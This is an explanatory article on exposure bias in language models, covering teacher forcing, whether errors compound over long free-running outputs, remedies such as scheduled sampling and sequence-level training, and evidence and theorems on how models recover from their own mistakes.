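# Training on text, generating freely: how the gap affects the predictability and control of language models

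## How language models are trained and how they are used

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it by having it predict the next piece of existing documents, mostly human writing from the web, trillions of times. To generate text after training, software draws the next piece from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the result, repeating until the answer ends.

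A language model is trained to continue text written by others, but when it is used, it increasingly continues its own. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think small mistakes compound, while others think models mostly recover from them. Whether mistakes compound affects how well anyone can predict or control what a model does over a long answer.

### Predicting text that someone else wrote

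Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are a single token, but the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. The prefix is all the tokens the model has available when it makes a prediction. In the book's running example, the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and a model with a toy vocabulary of four tokens gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

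Predicting one token at a time is enough to cover whole texts. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ into next-token factors:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This factorization is exact. If a model had every factor right, for every possible prefix, text sampled from it token by token would have exactly the same statistics as real text, even though the model was continuing its own output. Problems can therefore come only from factors the model gets wrong, and training does not check the factors for prefixes that never occur in the training data.

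Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside the network) so as to lower the log loss, which is the average surprise of the model at real text:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.44, that token adds 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the sum. If it gave the token a probability of 0.08, the token adds 2.53 nats. The loss cannot fall to zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty of the language itself, and any loss above that is the model's error.

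Every prediction in that sum starts from the true preceding tokens. Suppose the training text runs "So long and thanks for all" and, after "for", the model puts most of its probability on "your". The error adds to the loss, but the next prediction still starts from "for all". Jurafsky and Martin define this practice, teacher forcing, as always giving the model the correct history rather than its own best guess from the previous step. They compare it to Claude Shannon's guessing game, in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each wrong guess, so the player never has to continue from a mistake. Teacher forcing is also efficient because the true text is available from the start, which lets the hardware work on all the predictions in a passage at once.

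### Writing freely

In free-running generation, each token the model produces becomes part of its input, and nobody supplies the correct one. The software assembles the prompt, splits it into tokens and runs the network, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The software chooses one, appends it and runs the network again, until the model produces a special token that ends the response. Always choosing the most likely token gives generic and repetitive text, so most systems draw at random after adjusting the probabilities. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A value below 1 favours the likely tokens (at 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59), and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. Truncation sampling discards the unlikely tokens before the draw, for example by keeping only the k most probable. According to *Text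 Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024), a small k gives bland text and a large k gives incoherent text.

People make these adjustments because the tail of the distribution contains so many odd tokens that plain random drawing picks one fairly often, even though each is rare. Once drawn, an odd token stays in the prefix for everything that follows.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that a wrong choice early on can put the model in a state unlike any it met in training, where it has no basis for a good prediction and can make more bad choices. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the name exposure bias for the underlying mismatch, in which a model trained on true prefixes must continue prefixes it wrote itself. They were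 thinking of translations, summaries and captions, typically 10 to 30 words long.

The mismatch is simply a fact about the procedure. Whether it does damage is an empirical matter, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, usefully split the alleged damage into two claims. One is that a model writes worse when it continues its own text than when it continues real text. The other is that the distortion grows as the text gets longer. (Their own measurements found a limited effect and no growth.)

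On-policy text is text that the model itself generated, and off-policy text comes from any other source, such as a web page, a user's message, or another model's answer. Conversations contain both. In the prefix of an agent, a model that can call other programs, the two alternate more often because search results and file contents appear between the agent's own tokens.

Entropy is the spread of the model's distribution over next tokens:

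$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_\theta(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\log p_\theta(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The four-token example has an entropy of 1.21 nats, not far below the maximum for four tokens, 1.39. If "all" had a probability of 0.95 and "the" the remaining 0.05, the entropy would be 0.2. It is easy to mix up entropy and log loss. Log loss compares the model with real text, whereas entropy depends on the model's distribution alone, so a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy and high loss. The two notions meet when a model writes by plain random drawing: its average surprise at its own tokens then equals its average entropy.

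Training and use differ in the length of the text as well as in who wrote the prefix. Developers train models on windows of a fixed number of tokens. The baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model designs, had windows of about 8,000 tokens in pretraining (the main, text-predicting phase) and about 64,000 in a later phase for long documents.

| | Pretraining | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prefix? | Other people | Users, tools and, more and more as the answer runs on, the model |
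| How long does the text run? | Up to the fixed length of the window | Until the model produces an end token or reaches a limit |
| Are its start and end visible? | Often not, since windows can cut documents (document truncation) | The start usually is; the model has to produce the end |
| What counts as good? | A high probability for each single token | A good output as a whole |
| Do outputs have consequences? | No, the next input is the same whatever the model predicts | Yes, they become input, and an agent's outputs set off actions |

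Ranzato and colleagues treated the scoring of single words as a defect separate from exposure bias, because people and metrics evaluate a translation as a whole. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model in pretraining learns a distribution it cannot affect. Training therefore gives it no incentive to represent the consequences of its outputs or to distinguish its own writing from anyone else's.

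### From text predictor to assistant

The pretraining column describes how a base model is made. A base model has only learned to predict text. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess at what might come next in a document, but it doesn't answer the question. Nearly all the models that the public uses have also had post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

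*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the complete training pipeline for a family of open models. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then on another 50 or 100 billion to handle long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, these stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the selected material, so even the base model is not quite a pure predictor of found text. The reasoning version then went through three stages of post-training.

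Training models to follow instructions began with supervised examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. The model learns to predict the response token by token, still with teacher forcing. As *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) emphasises, the next input is the true token however wrong the prediction was, so the model only practises continuing from steps that the training treats as correct.

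Preference training came next. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better, so the data also carries information about what not to write. The two main methods differ in whether the model must train on its own responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model generates several responses, people rank them, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains on its own responses to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less compute and trains on a fixed set of better and worse responses, which may come from any source. The Olmo team used DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses reinforcement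 learning instead, so that the reward acts on the model's own responses.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the newest type of post-training. It needs tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or an essay that must contain certain keywords. The model writes a complete attempt $y$, the program returns a reward $r(y)$, and training raises the expected reward:

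$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

Unlike the log loss, this objective applies to text that the model itself generates, and it gives the whole text a single score. Ranzato and colleagues trained on this objective in 2015, using overlap with a reference text as the reward. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training and begin this stage with a model that already follows instructions.

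Post-training narrows the gap between training and use unevenly. In supervised fine-tuning, and generally in DPO, the model still trains on prefixes it did not write. In reinforcement learning, it writes them itself, as it does in on-policy distillation, where a stronger model scores the tokens it generates. None of these methods makes the training tasks identical to what users will later ask for.

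The training stages also change how a model responds to its own text. G. and Lindsey compared the entropy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on its own writing with its entropy on other models' answers at each stage. The base model showed essentially no difference. After training on supervised examples, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's part of a conversation. DPO extended the effect to other formats, and reinforcement learning enlarged it. The researchers were surprised that training on off-policy text was enough to make the model respond differently to on-policy text.

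In another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. Chat answers and web pages differ in many ways besides authorship, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. When G. and Lindsey compared answers to the same prompts, models of about this size had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers than on those of other models.

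### What "predictable" and "control" mean

At 0.02 nats, the next token is nearly certain. Such a model is predictable in one sense, but people use "predictable" for at least three properties, and evidence about one of them is little help in judging the others.

Predictability can mean three things. The first is how certain the next token is given the prefix, which entropy measures. The second is how stable the quality and character of an output stay over its length, such as whether the twentieth page is as accurate as the first and written in the same manner. Testing this requires comparing early and late parts of long outputs. The third is whether developers can forecast, before release, how the model will behave with real users and tasks. Testing this requires a forecast written down beforehand.

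Developers can't always predict what a model will write, even when its output involves no randomness. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same model with the same prompt gives the same text every time, but a developer who has never tried that prompt may have no idea what the text will be. The text may also become repetitive. Conversely, a model that invents names for characters in a story can have high entropy at each name while its developers know quite well what sort of names to expect.

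Control means getting a model to behave in a chosen way throughout an output. An instruction to be courteous, for example, does not control the model if the first page is courteous but the tenth is abusive.

### A low loss and a ruined text

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a model that shows how far a language model's behaviour can depart from what its log loss suggests. A slight variation on that model makes the arithmetic easy. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, one of which is a garbled symbol that never occurs in real text. As long as the symbol is absent from the prefix, the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 and divides the rest among the other tokens in exact proportion to their true probabilities. Once the symbol appears in the prefix, the model gives all 50,000 tokens equal probability at every later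 step.

On real text this model is nearly perfect. It gives each true token 99.9% of the probability it should have, which adds $-\ln 0.999\approx 0.001$ nats per token to its log loss. If real text has an uncertainty of 3 nats per token, the model's log loss is 3.001. Since no real prefix contains the symbol, teacher forcing never tests what the model does after it.

If the model generates 1,000 tokens by plain random sampling, the chance that it never produces the symbol is $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. So about 63% of the outputs contain the symbol, and everything after it is noise. Averaged over many outputs, about 37% of the tokens are noise, and the model's average surprisal on its own text is about 5.9 nats, nearly double its log loss. At 10,000 tokens, roughly one output in 22,000 is free of the symbol.

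The next token is about as predictable as in real text until the break, and then as unpredictable as it can be. Quality therefore holds steady and then collapses at a single step. A developer who knew about the 1 in 1,000 chance could forecast very accurately what share of outputs would be ruined, though not which ones. A developer who knew only the log loss would have no reason to expect any ruined outputs. This particular model is easy to control, because truncation sampling fixes the problem completely whenever it removes the symbol.

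This is a worst case, and Braverman and colleagues use theirs to show that no general guarantee is possible. For a lightly smoothed model whose log loss exceeds the floor by $\varepsilon$ per token, they prove that loss and the entropy of generated text can differ by at most about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\log M$ nats, where $M$ is the vocabulary size. With the numbers above, this limit is about 15 nats. Even pure noise reaches only 10.8, so the bound rules out nothing. But the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that real models fail. Nobody builds a permanent switch into a real network, and real text contains many typing errors, corrections and abrupt changes of subject, from which a model can learn how writing continues after something odd. The practical questions are how much one bad token raises the chance of another and how long that effect lasts.

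## The view that small errors compound

On this view, one bad token makes further bad tokens much more likely, and the damage lasts until the end of the text.

The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings contain few views from the edge of the road, so if the program drifts there, it has little to copy and steers worse. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, showed that teacher forcing can be described as imitation learning, where the prefix is the situation, the next token is the decision, and appending the token produces the next situation. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains only on situations the expert got into, just as teacher forcing trains only on true prefixes.

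### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the harm from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. A simple version of the argument has three steps.

Suppose a model makes a bad choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as all the text before that step is familiar. Its chance of making at least one bad choice by step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon t$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

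In the worst case, the model never returns to familiar text after its first mistake, and every later step is bad. Step $t$ is then bad only if the first mistake happened by step $t$, which has a probability of at most $\varepsilon t$.

Finally, add up the expected number of bad steps over a text of length $T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon t=\frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2}\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

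With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, this comes to about 5 bad steps. If errors did not spread, the expected number would be $\varepsilon T=0.1$, so spreading makes things fifty times worse. (The average of 5 is not typical of any one text. About 90% of the texts contain no mistake at all, and the rest have about 50 bad tokens each.)

The bound is usually written as $T^2\varepsilon$, which would give 10 here. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states it that way because it assumes only that the error rate averages $\varepsilon$ over the whole task. The errors may then all fall on the first step, where they do the most harm. The lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) contain an example of this kind. A learner with a 10% chance of a fatal first decision, and no other errors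 on the expert's path, has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps and loses about 10 steps on average. So nobody can prove a much better guarantee from the average error rate alone.

Mistakes don't have to be permanent to compound. Ross and colleagues also cite an example from sequence prediction whose formula gives 4.7 mistakes for the same numbers. The formula fits a row of bits in which each bit should copy the one before, so one slip makes the following bits wrong until a second slip flips them back.

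The bound is most worrying for long texts. The expected share of bad tokens is at most about $\varepsilon T/2$, so a model that writes ten times as much needs an error rate ten times lower to keep the same limit. To guarantee that on average no more than 1% of a 10,000-token answer is bad, the error rate on true prefixes would have to be about two in a million.

This argument depends on the worst-case assumption in the second step. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to avoid the worst case. The learner acts, the expert gives the right decision for each situation that arises, and the algorithm adds these labeled examples to the training data. With DAgger, the total cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert could recover from a learner's mistake within a few steps.

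### The chance of a flawless answer

A better-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. LeCun's posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("LLMs that are autoregressive models always err") reproduces, define $e$ as the probability that any generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

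$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

The probability that an answer is fully correct halves about every $\ln 2/e$ tokens, where $e$ is the chance of error at each token. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates a half-life of about 70 tokens at $e=1\%$ and about 700 at $e=0.1\%$. At 1%, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be fully correct. LeCun concluded that training can reduce $e$ but cannot remove the problem, and that solving it would require giving up token-by-token generation. At a New York University seminar in September 2025, he repeated that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and added that they are "not controllable", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

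The formula gives the chance that a text contains no errors, so a text with one error counts as a failure, however good the rest is. The quadratic bound is instead a limit on how many steps go wrong.

The algebra is right, but Miranda lists three assumptions that it needs:

- The error rate is constant, so token 5,000 is as risky as token 5.
- Errors are independent of one another.
- Errors are unrecoverable, so an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong.

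The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. If a model makes a slip in a proof and corrects it two lines later, the proof has left the tree of correct answers only if that tree excludes answers with corrected mistakes. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The replies to that assumption belong to the opposing view, that models recover.

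### Two remedies from 2015

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right next step after any mistake. But Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that, for text, there is generally no practical way to compute the best next word after an arbitrary string of words. Two groups found different ways around this problem in 2015.

Bengio and colleagues' method, scheduled sampling, trains a model on prefixes that include some of its own tokens. At each token, the software randomly chooses whether to add the true token or one the model generated to the prefix, and the model must predict the true next token either way. Training starts with only true tokens, and the probability of choosing the model's own rises as the model improves.

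On image captions, this raised the score for overlap with human captions (BLEU) from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team used it in the winning entry of a 2015 captioning contest. Always using the model's own tokens from the start of training cut the score to 11.2. Substituting random words from the vocabulary, instead of the model's own predictions, gave 29.2, so some of the benefit may come from practice with altered prefixes of any kind. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes that the method has to produce the training prefixes one token at a time, which gives up the main efficiency of teacher forcing.

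A more basic problem is that scheduled sampling takes the correct next word from the true text, even when the model has written something different. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the true text is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", scheduled sampling still trains it to produce "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the true text.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling, which replaces some words of the training text with the model's own, has an inconsistent training target. Even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would not learn the true distribution. Suppose that half of all texts are "thank you" and half are "good morning". When the model supplies the first word, that word is unrelated to the text that supplies the second, so the correct answer after "good" is counted as "you"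 half the time. A model that trains only on its own first words therefore does best by giving "you" and "morning" equal probability after either word, and half of its outputs are "good you" or "thank morning". If a fair coin decides whether each first word comes from the model or the text, a quarter of them are. Teacher forcing does not have this defect.

Huszár argued that, in the extreme case, the best model under scheduled sampling would learn which words are common at each position and ignore the prefix. Its earlier mistakes would then not affect its later predictions, but it would not write sensible text. Huszár suspected that the method had worked in the captioning contest partly because training stopped long before the model reached this optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a rival method, accepted the criticism.

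Ranzato and colleagues used sequence-level training, which rewards the finished text instead of checking each word against a reference. They began with a teacher-forced model, because a model that starts by guessing randomly among some 10,000 words almost never writes anything worth rewarding. The model then wrote the last two or three words of each training text itself and received a reward based on how much the whole text overlapped with the reference. Over time, the researchers had the model start writing earlier in each text, until it wrote everything.

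Translation scores rose from 17.7 to 20.7, and headline-writing scores rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on ROUGE, another overlap measure. Scheduled sampling reached 20.1 on translation but only 12.2 on headlines, below plain teacher forcing.

These gains are weak evidence about compounding, because the method changed two things. The model trained on its own prefixes, and it also trained on the score the researchers used to evaluate it. The second change clearly mattered, because when they scored headlines with BLEU instead, the model trained for ROUGE got 5.8 and the teacher-forced model got 8.2.

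### Fluent translations of nothing

Better evidence that a bad start can ruin what follows came from machine translation. For *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on medical text, IT documents, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". The judges found hallucinations in 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the others.

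To see why, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model, given a German sentence, assigned to the correct English translation and to an unrelated English medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar material, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities were similar. So once the opening words were wrong, the German source did little to correct the rest of the translation.

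On medical text, the later tokens showed a similar pattern, but the model favoured the correct opening much more strongly. In terms of the quadratic bound, the unfamiliar material raised $\varepsilon$, but errors already tended to spread without it.

Hallucination also increased with a wider search. Translation software often uses beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable one. On unfamiliar material, the better of the two teacher-forced models hallucinated in 27% of cases with one candidate and in 39% with 50. A wide search is more likely to keep a candidate with a bad opening, and the fluent text that follows is probable enough for that candidate to catch up with the others.

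Wang and Sennrich also tried minimum risk training, in which the model generates several translations and training shifts probability towards those closest to the reference. With four candidates in the search, hallucinations on unfamiliar material fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for the other, so about four-fifths of them remained. Scores on medical text did not change. The drop in hallucinations supports their conclusion that exposure bias partly causes them, although minimum risk training also changes what the training rewards, as Ranzato's method did.

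### Measuring the excess

None of these studies measured compounding directly. Arora and colleagues did, by comparing a model's error on its own prefixes with its error on real ones. Their unit of error is the model's extra surprise at each step, over and above the surprise that a perfect predictor would have. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the average extra surprise per token over the first $l$ tokens of real text, and let $R_l$ be the total over $l$ tokens when the model continues its own text. The excess accumulated error is

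$$\frac{R_l-l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l}$$

A value of zero means the model does no worse on its own prefixes than on real ones, and 100% means its errors are twice as large.

Nobody has a perfect predictor, so the researchers used a GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in. They compared it with the smallest ordinary GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They gave the smaller model 20,000 prompts, each the first 50 tokens of a passage from the same collection of articles, and had it continue each one up to a total of 512 tokens.

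| How the software chose tokens | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with five candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Always the most likely token | 61% | 90% |
| Random, from the top 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Plain random drawing | 39% | 19% |
| Random, from the 100 most likely tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Random, at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

(Human text scored 3% on repetition. For the most likely token, the caption of one of the paper's charts gives an excess of over 70%, which doesn't match the 61% in its table of results.)

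GPT-2's accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, as the theory predicts, but the effect was far smaller than the worst case. An excess of 61% means that errors were 1.6 times as large as they would have been without accumulation, whereas the worst-case bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ allows them to be 512 times as large at this length.

Every row of the table comes from the same network, so the error on real text is the same and only the prefixes differ. The differences are therefore hard to attribute to anything but the model's own output. It's less clear that accumulated error causes the repetition, as the paper suggests. Repetition could also increase the measured error, because a looping text is a strange prefix on which two versions of GPT-2 may disagree more. The stand-in is also a problem because it too learned from real articles, and nobody knows how good its predictions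 are after a page of repetition.

The paper also shows why perplexity, the standard score for language models, doesn't measure how errors compound. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, which is averaged only over prefixes from real text. In the experiment, log loss had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on real text, which is close to true by definition, but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own text. GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on Wikipedia articles, yet when it always picked the most likely token, it kept repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans".

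These results are dated, because the translation systems were small and specialised and GPT-2 is a 2019 base model with no post-training. But the argument is still current. *Foundations of Behavior Cloning*, a tutorial from March 2026, covers compounding errors in language models as well as robots, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* cites Arora and colleagues in arguing that models trained on flawless examples never learn to recover from failure.

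Later work that cites the paper does not always use its measure. *DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) cites it to explain why small models that learn from fixed text have trouble with their own mistakes, but its main results are grades from another model and overlap with reference answers. Current experiments on self-conditioning test whether a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in the prefix, so their results can't be compared directly with GPT-2's 61%.

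## The view that models recover from their errors

The quadratic bound depends on the assumption that a model never returns to familiar text after a mistake. On the recovery view, models usually do return, so most mistakes affect only a few words or steps. A long text therefore contains more mistakes than a short one but is no worse per page.

### Swapping the prefix

He and colleagues tested this in 2019 by varying whether the text a model continued was real or its own. If exposure bias does much harm, the model should write clearly better after real text. They trained a 16-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it 20 real words as a prompt, then 20 to 60 more words that were either real or generated by the model, and scored the model's next 20 words by their overlap with real articles.

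Real prefixes raised the scores by at most about 1%, and the gain did not grow with prefix length, even at 80 or 100 words. Human raters, scoring quality out of 5, gave an average of 3.74 after 20 real words and 3.72 after 20 words written by the model. After 60 words, the averages were 3.61 and 3.59.

The researchers then shuffled the words in the real prefixes. This lowered the overlap score by about 6% for 20-word prefixes and 10% for 60-word ones, so the model was sensitive to what came before. But the drop was smaller when the model generated some text after the shuffled prefix before scoring began. The published version, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), calls this self-recovery and suggests that it counteracts exposure bias.

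Overlap is an imprecise measure, because a continuation can resemble Wikipedia in general and have nothing to do with its prefix. For a more precise test, the researchers trained a small model on text written by a larger one, so they knew the true probability of every next word. Compared with its error on true prefixes, the small model's error was 1–3% larger on prefixes it had written itself and 87–89% larger on shuffled ones.

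Models could recover from errors over a hundred words and still accumulate some over several hundred, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the 39% excess that Arora and colleagues later found for GPT-2 under plain random drawing. Arora's team followed texts to 512 tokens and measured extra surprise, which has no upper limit when a model gives a plausible word almost no probability. The measure behind the 1–3% has a ceiling, so rare, severe errors count for less. Both experiments used small models without post-training, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix entirely would pass their test.

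Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that exposure bias is really a failure to generalise. By the chain rule, maximising the probability of the training text means training on true prefixes, and a large enough model trained this way can match its training data exactly. The difficulty is with text outside the data. Log loss on a test set penalises probability given to a sensible sentence missing from the set as much as probability given to a garbled one. Schmidt therefore saw remedies like scheduled sampling as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training text too closely. That fits the captioning experiment in which random words in the prefix gave part of the benefit. If Schmidt is right, anything that helps a model handle unfamiliar text should reduce the harm from exposure bias, even if training still uses only true prefixes.

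### How log loss can escape the quadratic bound

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) gave the recovery view unexpected support by proving that a model trained only on an expert's examples can avoid compounding errors without learning to recover.

Let $n$ be the number of example texts, $\Pi$ the set of models that training can choose from, and $R$ the highest total score a text can earn. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model trained with log loss scores on average no more than

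$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

below the expert. The length of the text does not appear. If each text gets a single score between 0 and 1, the logarithm is 100 and there are a million examples, the shortfall is at most 0.0008, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000. If every token can earn a point, $R$ equals the length $T$, and the limit grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

The quadratic argument multiplies by the length of the text twice, once to get from the error rate per token to the chance of any error in the text, and once to account for the damage that follows. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any error directly. If the learner and the expert start from the same point, their texts are identical until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether we measure it on the learner's text or the expert's. Examples written by the expert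 are therefore enough to estimate how often the learner will disagree with the expert.

Log loss suits this argument because the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. The faulty model from the opening section has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a garbled symbol at each token. Its loss is one nat higher than a perfect model's on a 1,000-token text, and 100 nats higher on 100 such texts. Training would soon lead to the perfect model instead, provided that the perfect model is among the available options.

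The theorem's main condition is that the true distribution lies within the model class, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. The guarantee is strongest when a model uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ tends to grow with the sequence length.

Human writers do not always continue a text in the same way, so the version of the theorem for experts who choose at random applies to language. Its error bound shrinks more slowly with the number of examples $n$, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, but it still does not depend on length if each text gets one score. If every token gets a score, the number of examples needed can grow with the square of the length in the worst case. Even interactive methods like DAgger cannot avoid this growth without further assumptions.

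In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. But in the one test with a language model, where a small transformer learned from an expert transformer to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex network, and the way the expert's weights grew supports their explanation.

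### When no available model fits

No network reproduces all human writing exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied this case. They compared the trained model with the best one in its class, using the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ between distributions over whole texts, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no text in common. They looked for guarantees of the form

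$$D^2(\text{trained},\text{true})\;\le\; C\cdot D^2(\text{best in class},\text{true})+\text{an error that shrinks with more data}$$

For ordinary log loss, $C$ can grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001, training may produce one with a squared distance of about 0.1 on 1,000-token texts (ignoring constants), and more data will not help. This happens because log loss becomes enormous when a model gives almost no probability to a text that does occur. Training can therefore favor a model that is slightly wrong at every token over one that is right on nearly every text but very wrong on a rare few.

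This amplification is avoidable in principle. A statistical technique called the ρ-estimator compares models on whole texts and keeps $C$ constant regardless of text length, but the computation is impractical for large classes of models. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can in general do better than a $C$ proportional to length. They call this limit the next-token prediction barrier.

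For simplified models in which only the final layer learns, they showed that no efficient algorithm of any kind can make $C$ grow more slowly than every power of the length, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Efficient algorithms can still reduce $C$ by a constant factor, for example to a tenth of the length, at least with a vocabulary of two tokens.

Neither result shows that real language models amplify their errors. The example behind the barrier uses separate parameters at each position, unlike a transformer, and its best model has an error of only $2^{-T}$, which remains negligible even when multiplied by the sequence length. The results do remove Foster and colleagues' guarantee, and the size of the problem depends on how badly the best available model fits.

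### Letting errors end

The formula $(1-e)^n$ treats every error as permanent. Miranda suggests replacing it with a chain that has two states, on track and off track, and a chance of moving back. Let $e$ be the chance of leaving the track at each step, $r$ the chance of returning, and $b_t$ the probability of being off track at step $t$. Then

$$b_{t+1}=(1-r)\,b_t+e\,(1-b_t)$$

and $b_t$ settles at $e/(e+r)$. With $e=1\%$ and $r=20\%$, that is $0.01/0.21$, or about 5%. The probability is already 4.3% after 10 steps and then hardly changes at any length. A text of 500 steps has about 24 steps off track on average, compared with about 402 if errors are permanent. LeCun's formula gives the same chance of a flawless text in both cases, $0.99^{500}$ or 0.7%.

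Whether models recover depends largely on what counts as drift. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure on which a paraphrase adds no drift, and drift begins only when the text takes on a meaning from which it cannot reach the right one. Recovery also doesn't always undo the damage, since a false figure on page 3 of a report remains there even if page 4 is sound.

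Models recover from some of their mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning. All the models corrected some of the errors, including models not advertised as trained to do so, but only R1, a reasoning model, avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined mistakes that agents made on their own while using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. (Both models date from 2025.)

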